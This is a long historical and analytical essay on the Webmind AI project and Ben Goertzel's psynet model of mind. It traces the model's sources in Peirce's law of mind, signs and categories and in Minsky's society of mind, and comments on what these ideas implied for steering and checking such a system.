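# The psynet model behind Webmind: its sources in Peirce, Minsky and complexity science, and what they implied for AI safety

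## Webmind, its builders and the psynet model in outline

Webmind was an artificial intelligence program that a New York company of the same name tried to build between 1997 and 2001. Most AI programs at the time did one narrow job, but Webmind's designers wanted a general intelligence that could hold a conversation, learn from experience and deal with any subject that came up. They worked from the psynet model, a theory of mind by the mathematician Ben Goertzel ("psy" for mind, "net" for network). According to the model, a mind is a large population of small processes that recognize patterns in the world and in one another, and that create, transform and destroy one another. Thoughts are supposed to emerge from the interactions among these processes instead of being written by a programmer, so it is fair to ask whether anyone could steer the resulting mind or keep it safe.

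The company ran out of money before the program worked. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) promised a first complete version within 18 to 24 months if new funding came. A couple of years later, the program would begin self-modification, rewriting its own source code to become more intelligent. He expected its intelligence to grow exponentially from there and perhaps set off the Singularity, the futurists' name for a runaway acceleration of technology by machines smarter than people. He guessed that the first version would be much less intelligent than a human overall, that a version to rival humans might follow within a couple of years, around 2005, and that a far superior one would probably come a few years after that.

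### The company and its people

Goertzel took a doctorate in mathematics in 1989, taught in Las Vegas and New Zealand, and by 1996 held a research post in cognitive science in Perth. Late that year Lisa Pazer, who had given up a job as a Wall Street analyst, came across his writing on the Web. Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after the company closed, that she was drawn to an article on the "global brain", an intelligence he expected to emerge from the world's computers and networks. He believed that a program able to read the Internet, understand much of it and write back to it could bring this about. Pazer asked whether his software could read the news and predict the markets from it, and he told her that this was easy compared with human-level intelligence.

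The two founded a company called Intelligenesis, which was later renamed after its product. The trade journalist John Rogers dated the founding to early 1997, while Goertzel in 2001 put it "three and a half years" before March of that year, which would be autumn 1997. Goertzel began coding in April 1997, and the company had no money until early 1998, when Pazer's family put in enough for a few months. By then there were six co-founders, among them Ken Silverman, a college friend who took over most of the early programming, and Jeff Pressing, a psychology professor who traded on the financial markets. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in money from its readers, and a small Chicago venture firm invested in early 1999. In April of that year Intelligenesis (1999) announced a new chief executive, the former currency and bond trader Andy Siciliano, and put its staff at more than 50.

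In Goertzel's account of 2001, the figure of 50 instead refers to the scientists and engineers on the AI project at its peak, spread over four continents. The whole company employed 130 people at one point, 60 of them in Brazil. According to his curriculum vitae, Goertzel managed more than 80 scientists and engineers and helped raise $21 million.

Four of these people matter most for the history of the model. Goertzel supplied the theory and led the research. Pei Wang, the first paid employee and later director of research, brought his own half-finished AI system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which was designed to draw conclusions from incomplete knowledge. Many of its ideas went into Webmind. Cassio Pennachin was a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte when he answered an online job advertisement in 1998 and offered to work for a month without pay. He later built up the Brazilian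 office, which rebuilt the core of the Webmind program in late 1999 and early 2000. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had been a researcher at Bell Labs without a bachelor's degree, and his work at Webmind ranged from office computers to AI theory. Goertzel remembered arguing with him late into the night about how to give a digital mind ready-made knowledge of language without hindering its ability to learn for itself.

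Webmind ran out of money in the spring of 2001 and shut on 2 April. An overseas media company had withdrawn from a planned investment after eight months of negotiation, and most of a replacement round had collapsed when one of the investors was caught up in a minor scandal. In its public statement, Webmind Inc. blamed the media company's withdrawal and said that it would very probably file for liquidation within weeks. It added that it had scheduled the AI Engine, its name for the full program, for completion in mid-2002. Goertzel was harder on the company in his essay, admitting that he and his colleagues had never come up with a product that was easy to sell, had marketed what they had badly, and had left themselves no financial cushion for a bad year.

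### Six books

Goertzel had published most of the theory before the company existed. In the introduction to *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), he traced it through four books. *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993) set out a philosophy and a mathematics of mind based on pattern, which he defined using theoretical computer science. *The Evolving Mind* (1993) treated natural selection in the same terms and argued that thinking is a kind of evolution. *Chaotic Logic* (1994) added the "cognitive equation", a formal rule for how a system of mental processes produces its successor, and applied it to language, belief and the self. The 1997 book named the combined theory the "psynet model" and tried to reconnect it with ordinary science. As the project ran and ended, he wrote two more books, *Wild Computing* (1999) and *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), which applied the model to computer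 networks.

These are odd books to use as evidence. Goertzel described the 1997 volume as a mixture of finished research, philosophical speculation and promising beginnings. In its defence, he argued that a science of complex systems resembles evolutionary biology or cosmology more than chemistry, because experiments are hard to run, and that a theory should therefore be judged by whether it makes sense of many things at once. The comparison has some merit, but it makes the psynet model look stronger than it is. Evolution and the Big Bang rule out many possible observations, whereas it is hard to name a fact about minds that the psynet model rules out. Goertzel did want a test, and he proposed a method for finding patterns in data that change over time and reported an exploratory trial on people's mood fluctuations. In 1996 he conceded that nobody had proved the model, and he offered it as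 "a way of understanding things".

### Pattern, attractor and chaos

The model rests on a few terms, the first of which is pattern. In *Unification of Science and Spirit*, Goertzel (1996) called a process a pattern in something if its result closely approximates that thing and the process is simpler than the thing. For example, the instruction "write 01 five hundred times" is a pattern in the thousand-digit string 010101 and so on, because it reproduces the string exactly in 27 characters. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut. For strings, the length of a program is a natural measure of simplicity. For a face or a mood there is no obvious measure, so the observer has to choose one, and what counts as a pattern depends partly on that choice. Goertzel accepted this and, because he took a mind to consist of patterns, also accepted that mind depends partly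 on the observer.

An emergent pattern is a pattern present in two things together but in neither alone. His example was a sentence cut in half at its semicolon, since neither half contains the sentence's meaning. A more exact example is a list of a thousand coin tosses copied onto a second sheet. Neither sheet has a pattern of its own, but the pair does, because "the second sheet repeats the first" is far shorter than the list on the second sheet.

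The other terms come from the mathematics of change. One small formula is enough to show all of them, the logistic map, which *From Complexity to Creativity* introduces as the grandfather of the field's "toy" systems:

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, r is a constant, and each result goes back into the formula as the next x. If r is 2 and x starts at 0.1, the values run 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486, 0.4996 and approach 0.5. They also approach 0.5 if x starts at 0.8. The number 0.5 is an attractor, a state that a changing system tends towards and then stays in. Some attractors are cycles of several states that the system visits in turn. Others, called strange attractors, are more complicated sets of states in which the system never settles into a fixed point or a simple cycle.

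All the starting states that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. With r at 2, the basin of 0.5 is every number strictly between 0 and 1. Zero is outside the basin because a run that starts there stays there. Goertzel compared the birth of a mind to crystallization. A seed crystal dropped into the right solution puts the whole solution into the basin of the crystal's form, and the solution then crystallizes without further help. In the same way, he thought, a few processes that produce one another could draw in others until a mind formed. The builder of such a mind chooses a starting point and some conditions, and the dynamics determine what develops from them, so much depends on how well the builder knows the basins.

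When r is 4, two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 are still close after eight steps, at 0.448 and 0.475. After twelve steps they are far apart, at 0.554 and 0.147. This behavior is called chaos. The rule has no randomness in it, but its results look random because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Since we can't measure a real system's starting state perfectly, we can't predict a chaotic system in detail for long.

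Goertzel thought there was some prospect of steering a mind even if it is chaotic in this sense. His reason was the opening claim of *Chaotic Logic*, that complex self-organizing systems are unpredictable in detail but "interestingly predictable on the level of structure". For example, one can say a good deal about what sort of thoughts a person has without being able to forecast the next one. He contrasted such systems with simple chaotic ones, which he took to be almost entirely unpredictable at both levels. That slightly overstates the contrast, since mathematicians know exactly how often a typical run of the logistic map at r = 4 visits each part of the interval. The university lecture notes *Self-Organization and Emergent Complex Behavior* make a similar but more modest claim, that even a chaotic attractor usually confines a system to a small part of the states open to it.

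Goertzel put the claim forward as the starting point of a book, without proving that it holds for a mind. Three years later, in *From Complexity to Creativity*, he called the idea that the methods behind the toy examples would carry over to richer systems "a promissory note", and said that anyone modelling real ones had to make do with rough qualitative reasoning and computer simulation. A safety argument that relies on predictable structure would need those methods to carry over.

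### The model in eight points

In his April 2001 article Goertzel reduced the psynet model to eight statements. In plain words they come to this:

1. A mind is a system of small processes that can transform, create and destroy one another. In the 1990s Goertzel called these processes magicians, because each can change others as if by a spell; by 2001 he preferred "actors".
2. Many magicians work by recognizing patterns, in the world or in other magicians. Others act directly on their surroundings.
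3. Magicians pass attention to the magicians to which they are related. In a computer, attention comes down to a share of the processing time.
4. A thought or a feeling is a group of magicians that keep producing and reinforcing one another, and that is to some extent useful for the system's goals.
5. Such groups build up into a network of attractors, with larger attractors made out of smaller ones.
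6. The network has two structures at once, a hierarchy of categories and control and a web of associations. Goertzel called the combination the dual network.
7. Memory is finite, so a mind keeps conclusions after it has lost the evidence for them. It therefore needs magicians that can work with such "ungrounded" patterns, and what they do is reasoning. A mind may remember that birds fly and that flying things can fall, have no memory of any bird falling, and still conclude that birds can fall.
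8. Some magicians have the goal of recognizing the whole mind as a pattern. They are its self.

Goertzel's 1996 version had five points. It left out attention, reasoning and the self, and it described thoughts only as systems that maintain themselves, without mentioning their usefulness to goals. By 2001 he had spent four years trying to get a program to do things for customers, which may partly explain why he added usefulness.

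Self-production and forgetting keep such a population in order. In self-production, magicians produce one another and so preserve what is already there. Forgetting is necessary because a mind makes far more magicians than it can store. By continually creating variants and discarding the less useful ones, the mind evolves by natural selection. Goertzel saw this evolution as the creative side of the mind and self-production as the conservative side.

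He was also definite that most of the intelligence lies in the relations among magicians and in the patterns that arise when many of them interact, though a single magician may have a little. He admitted that this makes such a program difficult to write and debug, because each part gets its meaning largely from its interactions with the others. For the same reason, it would be difficult to check the program for dangerous tendencies, since an inspector could read every part and learn rather little about the whole.

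Goertzel drew ten requirements for an AI system from the eight points. For example, the system must consist of entities that act on one another, have a rich supply of perceptions and a world to act in, and exist among similar systems, because a mind learns what it is partly by watching others like itself. He observed that no earlier AI design met all ten, which is less significant than it sounds because he derived the list from his own theory.

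The eight points are also far from a design. In his essay on the bankruptcy, Goertzel wrote that the model "just told you how not to do it" and pointed in roughly the right direction. His first attempt at a program based on it, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. Building the Webmind software, in which nodes and links served as magicians, took years of further decisions that the theory did not settle.

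### What the builders meant by intelligence

Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He understood complexity in terms of pattern. In the 1996 account, an intelligent system solves subtly patterned problems in surroundings that are unpredictable in detail but somewhat predictable in their overall pattern. The definition deliberately covers only behaviour, not the system's internal workings. It does not require a machine to pass for human, which Goertzel considered a poor guide for engineers.

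Wang defined intelligence, roughly, as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, an intelligent system has limited memory and computing power, and new tasks, each with a deadline, can arrive at any moment. It guesses when it cannot deduce, accepts new knowledge even when that conflicts with what it already knows, and reorganizes itself as it learns. Goertzel thought that any real system able to meet his own definition would need nearly all of these properties. He suspected that this could be proved mathematically, but he did not attempt a proof.

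For Webmind the complex environment was the Internet, and version 1.0 had six goals. It was meant to converse in simple English, learn what its users liked and bring it to them, exchange ideas with other copies of itself, write up its discoveries, and predict economic and political data. It was also meant to report on its own state and adjust its own settings to do the rest better, which was a first small step towards self-modification. Goertzel conceded that whether these goals were complex enough to call Webmind "intelligent" was subjective.

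Neither definition depends on which goals a system has. By Goertzel's standard, a machine that pursued a harmful aim on the Internet would be just as intelligent as one that pursued a kind aim with equal skill. A Webmind's benevolence would therefore have to come from its design, its upbringing, or some general tendency of self-organizing minds.

### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence, of unequal quality, bear on that question. The theoretical books record what Goertzel took from earlier thinkers and what he believed, but they don't show that minds work that way. He also made mathematical claims about the model, though he wrote in 2001 that he had tried for years to turn it into a rigorous theory and failed. The software and its trials can show what the engineers got running. Letters and essays record what the builders thought about danger, including some from a 2002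 dispute over Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to stay beneficial to humans while it improves itself. The systems that Goertzel and his colleagues built later give some idea of how the old assumptions held up.

Nearly all the testimony about Webmind is Goertzel's own. He wrote the two fullest accounts in April 2001, while he was telephoning possible investors to keep the work alive, so he had every reason to call the machine three-quarters finished, as he did in one of them. In the same essay he admitted that the program ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Such admissions deserve more trust than his forecasts because they did not serve his interests. The outside sources add little, since Rogers largely repeated what the company told him and the press releases are promotional.

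The staff did not all think alike. One engineer, Youlian Troyanov, swung every few months between believing AI was easy and believing it was impossible. After the closure, two colleagues who found the AI Engine too complicated set out to build simpler thinking machines on their own. Wang had his own theory of intelligence before he joined. Because there is so little from any of them in their own words, statements here about what the builders thought are often based on what Goertzel wrote.

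## What the model took from Peirce: signs, categories and the law of mind

Goertzel credited the psynet model's rule for moving attention to Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and logician who helped found the modern theory of signs. Goertzel also adopted Peirce's three categories and added a fourth. His definition of a pattern resembles Peirce's definition of a sign, although he did not present it that way. Together these ideas determine what a thought, and therefore a goal, means in such a mind.

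### The law of mind

Near the start of *The Law of Mind* (1892), Peirce wrote that mental action has only one law: ideas tend to spread continuously and to affect other ideas that stand to them in "a peculiar relation of affectibility". As an idea spreads, it loses intensity, especially its power to affect other ideas, but it becomes more general and fuses with them.

He arrived at this through a puzzle about memory. If an idea is an event in somebody's consciousness, it is gone once it is over, and what we call its return is a new event. It is then unclear how the old idea can still influence anything. A stand-in for the past idea would not help, because nobody could hold the two together to relate them. Peirce concluded that consciousness always covers an infinitely short stretch of time, and that each stretch overlaps the next, so an unbroken series of steps connects the past with the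 present. Much of the essay is therefore mathematics, about what makes a line continuous and whether infinitely small quantities make sense (he thought they did). An online exhibition note on the essay, *Essential Architectonic Building Blocks*, identifies this doctrine of continuity, which Peirce called synechism, as the essay's central tenet.

To explain how one idea affects another, Peirce said that every idea has three elements: its quality as a feeling, the energy with which it affects other ideas, and its tendency to bring other ideas along. As the idea spreads, the quality hardly changes, the energy falls fast and the tendency grows. His example was the color of a cardinal's robes, which he had not seen for years. He did not remember the red as dull, but the memory called up so many other reds that he could no longer pick out the original.

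Under Peirce's law of mind, a mind that has reacted in some way becomes more likely, but never certain, to react that way again. If habits were absolutely binding, no new ones could form and intellectual life would soon stop, so he considered this uncertainty essential to mental law rather than a defect in it.

### From spreading ideas to spreading attention

In the 1999 version of the psynet model, the basic law of a mind's dynamics is that a magician passes some of its attention to other magicians with which it shares meaning. Goertzel wrote that Peirce had stated this law more clearly than anyone. In Goertzel's version, what Peirce called ideas become magicians, their power to affect one another becomes attention (permission to act on other magicians), and "affectibility" becomes shared meaning. Peirce had said that he could not tell how far the influence of ideas on one another goes,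 and Goertzel tried to quantify it.

He took the meaning of a magician A to be a set of patterns, m(A). In the formulas below, bars mean the number of patterns in a set, ∩ means the patterns two sets share, ∪ means the patterns in either set, each counted once, and A # B means A and B taken together.

- Symmetric sharing: |m(A) ∩ m(B)| / |m(A) ∪ m(B)|
- Asymmetric sharing: |m(A)| / |m(A) ∪ m(B)|
- Emergent sharing: |m(A # B) − m(A) − m(B)| / |m(A) ∪ m(B)|

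Suppose A has six patterns, B has four, and they share three. The pool then holds seven different patterns, so symmetric sharing is 3/7. Asymmetric sharing is 6/7 for A and 4/7 for B. If combining A and B produces two patterns that neither has alone, emergent sharing is 2/7. Goertzel's sets were fuzzy, meaning that a pattern can partially belong to one, but this example uses whole numbers for simplicity.

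Symmetric sharing is a sensible measure of how alike two things are, but the asymmetric formula can give a high score to things that share nothing. Goertzel wanted it to capture the relation between a category and its members. It correctly gives a robin a score of 1 for the category "bird", because every pattern in "bird" is also in the robin. But if the robin has fifty patterns and "prime number" has five, with none in common, the robin still scores 50/55, or 0.91, because having more patterns raises its score. Dividing the number of shared patterns by the number in the category would fix this.

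The emergent formula has a different problem. Goertzel defines m(A) to include patterns that emerge between A and other things, so subtracting m(A) removes the patterns that the formula is meant to count, and the 2/7 becomes zero. The formula works only if m(A) means the patterns in A alone. These slips are small, but they suggest that Goertzel meant the formulas as sketches. The software did the spreading with a variant of ordinary neural-network arithmetic.

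The rule also doesn't specify how much attention a magician passes on. A could, for example, give away 20 units in proportion to symmetric sharing. If A's only partners are B, at 3/7, and C, at 1/7, then B gets 15 units and C gets 5. B then passes on part of its 15, and the amounts shrink as attention spreads outwards, much as ideas lose force when they spread in Peirce's account.

In 2001 Goertzel rephrased Peirce's law of mind in modern terms: the mind is an associative memory network, and each idea stored in it continually acts on the ideas with which the memory associates it. A Peirce scholar would object to this version on two grounds. First, it treats ideas as things that can be stored. Peirce did not mind people talking that way, but his theory treats ideas as events that never recur. The second and more serious objection is that it drops the word "continuously", when continuity was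 the point of Peirce's essay. He argued at length that separate ideas could not be connected at all unless something continuous ran between them, whereas Webmind's nodes and links were separate software objects.

The attention rule also covers only about half of the law. It makes ideas spread and fade, but it doesn't make them more general or fuse them with one another. Webmind used separate processes for those changes, including one that picked important nodes and combined or split them to make new ones.

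The part of Peirce's law of mind that the model keeps is close to a mechanism AI researchers already had. A neuron in an artificial neural network passes activation to the neurons connected to it, and Goertzel remarked on the likeness. Peirce gave him a different reason to adopt the rule, which was its psychological importance rather than its loose imitation of a brain.

### Three categories and a fourth

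Peirce admitted to a leaning towards the number three, and built his philosophy on three categories called First, Second and Third. *The Hidden Pattern* (Goertzel, 2006) quotes his descriptions of them at length. First is whatever a thing is independently of anything else. As an example, Peirce asked his readers to imagine the color magenta with all memory and thought wiped out, so that there is nothing to compare it with. Second is reaction, as when a blindfolded person runs into a post. Third is mediation, in which one thing brings two others into relation, and it includes laws, habits and general ideas.

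The categories are aspects of things more than kinds of things. *A Perfusion of Signs*, a book on sign theory, identifies all three in a musical performance: First in the immediate impression, Second in the notes as they actually sound in space and time, and Third in the structures that relate notes, rhythms and harmonies to one another.

Goertzel applied the scheme to his software twice, with different results. In 2001 he described Webmind's nodes and links as Firsts, their interactions as Seconds, and the resulting patterns of relationship as Thirds. In 2006 he applied it to Novamente, the AI system he worked on after Webmind. This time he classed the relationships in the program as Thirds, so links had moved from First to Third. The electrical reactions in the chip were Seconds, and First was raw experience, which the engineers did not address explicitly. Peirce's categories are flexible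 enough to allow both readings, but a scheme that fits much the same sort of software either way can't have guided its design. Goertzel seems to have used it to describe designs he had arrived at by other means.

Goertzel took the fourth category, synergy, from his friend Kent Palmer, who had written a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The Structure of Theoretical Systems in Relation to Emergence* (1982). Most of their discussions were in long e-mail exchanges between 1994 and 1997. Goertzel also cited the psychologist Carl Jung, who regarded four as the number of wholeness. Goertzel defined a Fourth as a web of relationships that sustain one another, so that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. In Webmind, the Fourths were to be stable, self-sustaining ideas.

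Peirce had a logical argument for stopping at three categories. A relation among three things, (a, b, c), cannot be reduced to pairs. It can be written as (a, x), where x stands for the pair (b, c), but the statement "x = (b, c)" itself relates three things, x, b and c. A relation among four things, (a, b, c, d), can be reduced to smaller relations. If x = (c, d) and y = (b, x), it can be written as (a, y), and none of these statements relates more than three things. The third category is therefore necessary, and a fourth would add nothing.

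Goertzel accepted the argument's logic but disputed its scope. He replied that the argument is about relationships, so it naturally ends at the category of relationship. Someone who cared only about physical reactions could argue the same way for stopping at two categories, and someone who cared only about raw experience could argue for stopping at one. He thought it still made sense to ask whether a further level goes beyond relationship, as relationship goes beyond reaction.

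This is a fair answer to the claim that a fourth level is impossible, but it doesn't show that synergy is such a level. A web of mutually supporting relationships is still made of relationships. Goertzel identified Fourth with emergent pattern and classed pattern itself as Third, so a Peircean could reply that his Fourth is an important kind of Third. Goertzel still had a reason to want a fourth category, because thoughts in the psynet model are groups of magicians that keep one another in existence, and Peirce's three categories have no special place for that.

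### Signs and patterns

Peirce defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The sign creates another sign in that person's mind, perhaps a more developed one, which Peirce called the interpretant. If smoke is the sign and a fire is its object, the interpretant might be the thought that something is burning. That thought is also a sign, and may lead to the thought that it is time to leave.

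Goertzel's patterns also represent things, but always as something simpler. He held that any representation needs three entities: the thing represented, A; the thing that represents it, B; and a recognizer, C, that takes B as a representation of A. He wrote this as C(B) = A, meaning that C transforms B into A. For example, if A is a thousand-digit string that repeats 01, B is the short instruction for writing it, and C is whatever carries out the instruction.

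A and B correspond well enough to Peirce's object and sign, but C resembles an interpreter rather than an interpretant, which is what interpretation produces. C turns the instruction into the string itself, or something very close to it, whereas Peirce's reader of the word "fire" ends up with another sign rather than a fire. That sign can lead to more signs, and this chain has no counterpart in the formula. The formula also requires B to be simpler than A, while a sign can be more complex than its object, as when an elaborate royal seal stands for the plain word "approved". Both accounts hold that a thing represents something only if someone, or some process, takes it as a representation.

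Readers have to draw this parallel themselves, because Goertzel gave his definition without mentioning Peirce. He brought Peirce in only later, as the source of the attention rule. In a chapter of *Wild Computing* on semiotics, the study of signs, Goertzel (1999) credited Cliff Joslyn of Los Alamos with pointing out its connection with autonomy, again without mentioning Peirce. He came closer to the parallel in 2006, when he wrote that with three entities one can create a symbol that stands for a reaction between the other two, but he was explaining the category of Third, not Peirce's theory of signs.

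Goertzel acknowledged a debt to Peirce for the three kinds of inference, deduction, induction and abduction, which he gave a central role in Novamente. Peirce's essay of 1892 calls abduction "hypothesis". In its example, a traveler meets a man on a train who holds several opinions typical of a "mugwump", a reform-minded type in the American politics of the day, and infers that the man has all the other marks of one. Abduction in *Wild Computing* is more inventive, because it produces an idea of a kind of thing the program has not encountered, instead of assigning something to a known kind. A program that knows about stars but has no experience of quasars forms an idea of a quasar by transforming its idea of a star.

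### How far the debt goes

Peirce's influence is easiest to document in *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), where Goertzel needed a reason why a mind may expect the patterns it has seen to continue. He agreed with David Hume that no argument can justify this expectation, so he assumed a principle, which he named after Peirce, that a habit tends to extend itself unless another habit restrains it. He used "habit" almost as a synonym for "pattern". Peirce had supported the principle with a story about the origin of the universe, in which weak habits arise by chance and one of them, the tendency to form habits, strengthens itself and all the others. Goertzel found the story intriguing but full of hidden assumptions, and preferred to take the principle as given.

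Goertzel also strengthened it by claiming that the more intense a pattern is, the more likely it is to continue. His own examples show how little this helps to predict which pattern will continue. Suppose a computer prints five ten-digit numbers, all ending in 0, and the fifth is 1010101010. The sixth begins 010101010. Its last digit could be 0, as in the first five numbers, or 1, which would continue the alternation. Goertzel called this a borderline case and left it to intuition.

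Goertzel noted that the principle can hold only in a world where small differences in past structure do not lead to large differences in future structure. In 1993 he acknowledged that he was assuming this condition about the universe without proving it. His later claim that complex systems are predictable in their structure, though not in detail, requires something similar to be true of minds. Anyone forecasting a Webmind's character from its past behavior would be relying on the same condition.

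According to Goertzel, the idea of pattern itself did not come from Peirce. He recalled in 2006 that he had decided at sixteen that mind and world are nothing but pattern, after reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but before reading Peirce. In 1996 he had also named Hofstadter as the likely source, and had traced his interest in self-organization to general systems theory. When he read Peirce a little later, he found the idea very familiar and was somewhat frustrated that Peirce had not taken it further. Both accounts are recollections from many years afterwards, but they agree.

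Other parts of the model draw on other thinkers. *Wild Computing* describes the system of magicians as "merely one small step beyond Neural Darwinism", the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory that groups of neurons undergo a kind of natural selection. *Chaotic Logic* credits the linguists Ferdinand de Saussure and Benjamin Lee Whorf with the view that language consists of pattern. Peirce supplied a principle about habits, a classification of inferences and a good deal of vocabulary, but most of the model's mechanisms derive more directly from other work.

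### Meaning as a web of relations

All this leads to a theory of what concepts mean. For Goertzel the meaning of a thing is the set of all patterns related to its occurrence. The meaning of "cat" includes kittens, litter boxes, dead birds, barking dogs and tigers, some of them more strongly than others. In *Wild Computing* he suggested a way to calculate how strongly a pattern belongs to the meaning of something in a given situation:

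degree = intensity of the pattern in the situation × its correlation with the thing

Intensity is itself the product of two factors, how accurately the pattern reproduces the situation and how much it simplifies it. The instruction "write 01 five hundred times" reproduces a thousand digits perfectly, so the first factor is 1. It is 27 characters long, so the second is (1000 − 27)/1000, or 0.973. If a certain printer fault tends to produce such strings, and the correlation between fault and pattern is 0.5, the pattern belongs to the meaning of "printer fault" to a degree of 0.5 × 0.973, or about 0.49. Goertzel held that nobody could compute the full meaning of anything this way, only approximate it.

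On this view, a dictionary defines words only in terms of other words. If a horse is an animal with hooves and a mane, one still has to know what hooves and manes are. Goertzel therefore wanted Webmind to connect at least some of its words with its own experience, which he called grounding. It could learn "two" partly from the number of people logged on to it, and "big" from file sizes. It would have no direct experience of horses but could still reason about them, much as Goertzel had been able to reason about Prague from novels and guidebooks before going there. He thought that reasoning must fail if too many of a mind's symbols lack grounding.

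Grounding limits how much a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, but it does not make that meaning easier to inspect. Goertzel expected a grounding to be a complicated product of experience, "unlikely to be transparently comprehensible" in the way a definition is, and impossible to put into words at any reasonable length.

Meanings that consist of relations can also change because of changes elsewhere. In the example with six and four patterns, suppose that A forgets two of the three patterns it shares with B. A and B now have four patterns each and share one, and the pool still holds seven. Symmetric sharing has dropped from 3/7 to 1/7, so B will probably receive less attention from A, although nothing inside B has changed.

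The same applies to goals. Goertzel planned to make users' happiness one of Webmind's basic goals. What that required would depend on everything the program had come to connect with users and with happiness, so it could shift as the program learned and forgot, even if nobody changed the goal itself. This possibility became an argument in the 2002 dispute over whether an AI's values can stay fixed. In *The Law of Mind*, Peirce had welcomed something similar in people. He wrote that if a person's ends were all explicit from the start, there would be no room for growth and so no personality, because "the mere carrying out of predetermined purposes is mechanical". He did not have to consider artificial minds, whose builders might need some of their purposes to stay fixed.

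## Minsky's society of mind: what was shared and what was changed

Peirce gave Goertzel principles for a theory of mind but no parts that a programmer could build. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had already described such parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his theory, the mind is a large collection of "agents", processes so simple that none of them needs any intelligence, and intelligence comes from the connections among them. Whenever an agent would have to do something complicated, Minsky replaced it with a group of simpler agents, because an agent with a mind of its own would itself need explaining. He called a group of agents an agency when he was considering what it could do as a whole.

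Minsky's theory in *The Society of Mind* sounds a lot like the psynet model. Goertzel knew the book but wrote little about it, and the two designs keep their processes in order in different ways.

### A child building a tower

Minsky's main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder is active, and its specialty is making towers. Builder never touches a block. It only switches on other agents:

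1. Begin chooses a place for the tower.
2. Add extends the tower by one block. It switches on Find, which uses See to locate a free block, then Get, which uses Move and Grasp to pick the block up, and then Put, which uses Move and Release to set it on top.
3. End checks the height. If the tower is still too low, Add runs again.

Minsky's agent Builder appears from the outside to know how to build towers, but inside it has only switches. The skill lies in which agents switch on which others, so a list of the agents would not be enough to predict what they do together. Goertzel thought much the same about the magicians in his psynet model.

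The example came from a robot with a mechanical hand and a camera, which Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later paper on the theory, describes the robot's task as copying structures that it saw built from children's blocks. This took hundreds of small programs, and it was hard to handle details that people never think about, such as making sure that Find does not choose a block that is holding up the tower. Minsky wrote that this work led to the theory more than anything he had learned about psychology. The robot is good evidence that a simple skill can require many processes, but weaker evidence that a child's mind divides the work in the same way. Minsky acknowledged that nobody had yet simulated the theories in the book, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough.

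He then added Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down. Suppose the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer two agents conflict, the weaker the agent in charge of both becomes against its own rivals. Play-with-Blocks, which is in charge of Builder and Wrecker, therefore loses ground to Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, the agent above them, Play, loses ground to Eat and Sleep. Once Sleep takes over, Play no longer restrains Wrecker, which knocks the tower down with a single kick.

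Some agents have no fixed place in this chain of command. See may need Move to push a block out of its line of sight, and Move needs See to keep the arm clear of obstacles, so each works for the other. Minsky called this arrangement a heterarchy. Goertzel used the same word for the web of associations in his dual network.

### Memory, censors and the B-brain

Minsky called his agents of memory K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". A K-line attaches to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem. Switching it on later reactivates those agents and partly returns the mind to its earlier state. Minsky's student Kenneth Haase compared this to smearing your hands with red paint before you repair a bicycle. The tools you use get red marks, so you know which ones to take out next time.

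The attachments are strongest at a middle level of detail. If the child grows up and wants to build a house, Find, Get and Put will still be useful. Begin and End are too specific to towers, and Grasp is too specific to small blocks.

Other agents store memories of what not to do. A suppressor detects the mental state that once led to a mistake and blocks the action just before it happens. A censor acts earlier, in the states that usually come before the bad idea, and diverts the mind to other thoughts. If kicking the tower once hurt the child's foot, a suppressor would stop the next kick, while a censor would keep the idea of kicking from coming up.

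Censors save time but need much more memory. If each mental state can follow from ten others, a censor has to recognize ten states to work one step ahead, a hundred to work two steps ahead, and a thousand to work three. Minsky concluded that a mind cannot solve complex problems just by avoiding errors, because it also needs a positive plan. Too many active censors would hinder planning by rejecting every sketchy idea before the mind could develop it, so a mind sometimes has to suppress them.

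Minsky also imagined dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses the outside world and acts on it. The B-brain is connected only to the A-brain, and can detect, for example, that the A-brain is repeating itself or is lost in detail, and interrupt it. Minsky compared the B-brain to a management consultant, who can assess a client's methods without understanding the client's trade. Because the B-brain doesn't understand the A-brain's work, it might interrupt a useful calculation, such as adding up a long column of numbers, which looks like a repetitive loop. Minsky also warned that if the two parts watched each other too closely, the whole system might become unstable.

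### What Goertzel wrote about Minsky

There is little written evidence that Goertzel drew on Minsky for the psynet model. In *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that many cognitive scientists see the mind as "a hodge-podge of special-case algorithms" without any overall structure, and he credited Minsky with summarizing this view well. Goertzel wanted to answer general questions about the mind, and he cited this view as a way that others dismissed them.

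A year later, in *Chaotic Logic*, he was more favorable. He classed Minsky's theory with those that treat mind as a system of processes, and called it a significant advance on standard "top-down" AI, though "severely flawed" by its reliance on ideas from rule-based programs. He then promised to go far beyond several earlier approaches, including Edelman's Neural Darwinism and "societal computer architecture", presumably Minsky's theory.

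The criticism applies to Builder, which follows fixed steps, but less so to K-lines, which work through connections of varying strength and so partly resemble Webmind's links.

When Goertzel presented the psynet model itself, he cited researchers other than Minsky. Goertzel (1997), in *The Psynet Model*, illustrated hierarchical control with the robots of Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, who built simple modules first and then added higher ones to regulate them loosely. Goertzel (1999), in *Mind as Network and Emergence*, credited Edelman but did not mention Minsky. Goertzel (1995), in *The Miraculous Mind Attractor*, wrote that his books owed relatively little to individual colleagues, although he had taken many ideas from the research literature. That literature included Minsky's book, but these passages do not show that any particular mechanism came from it.

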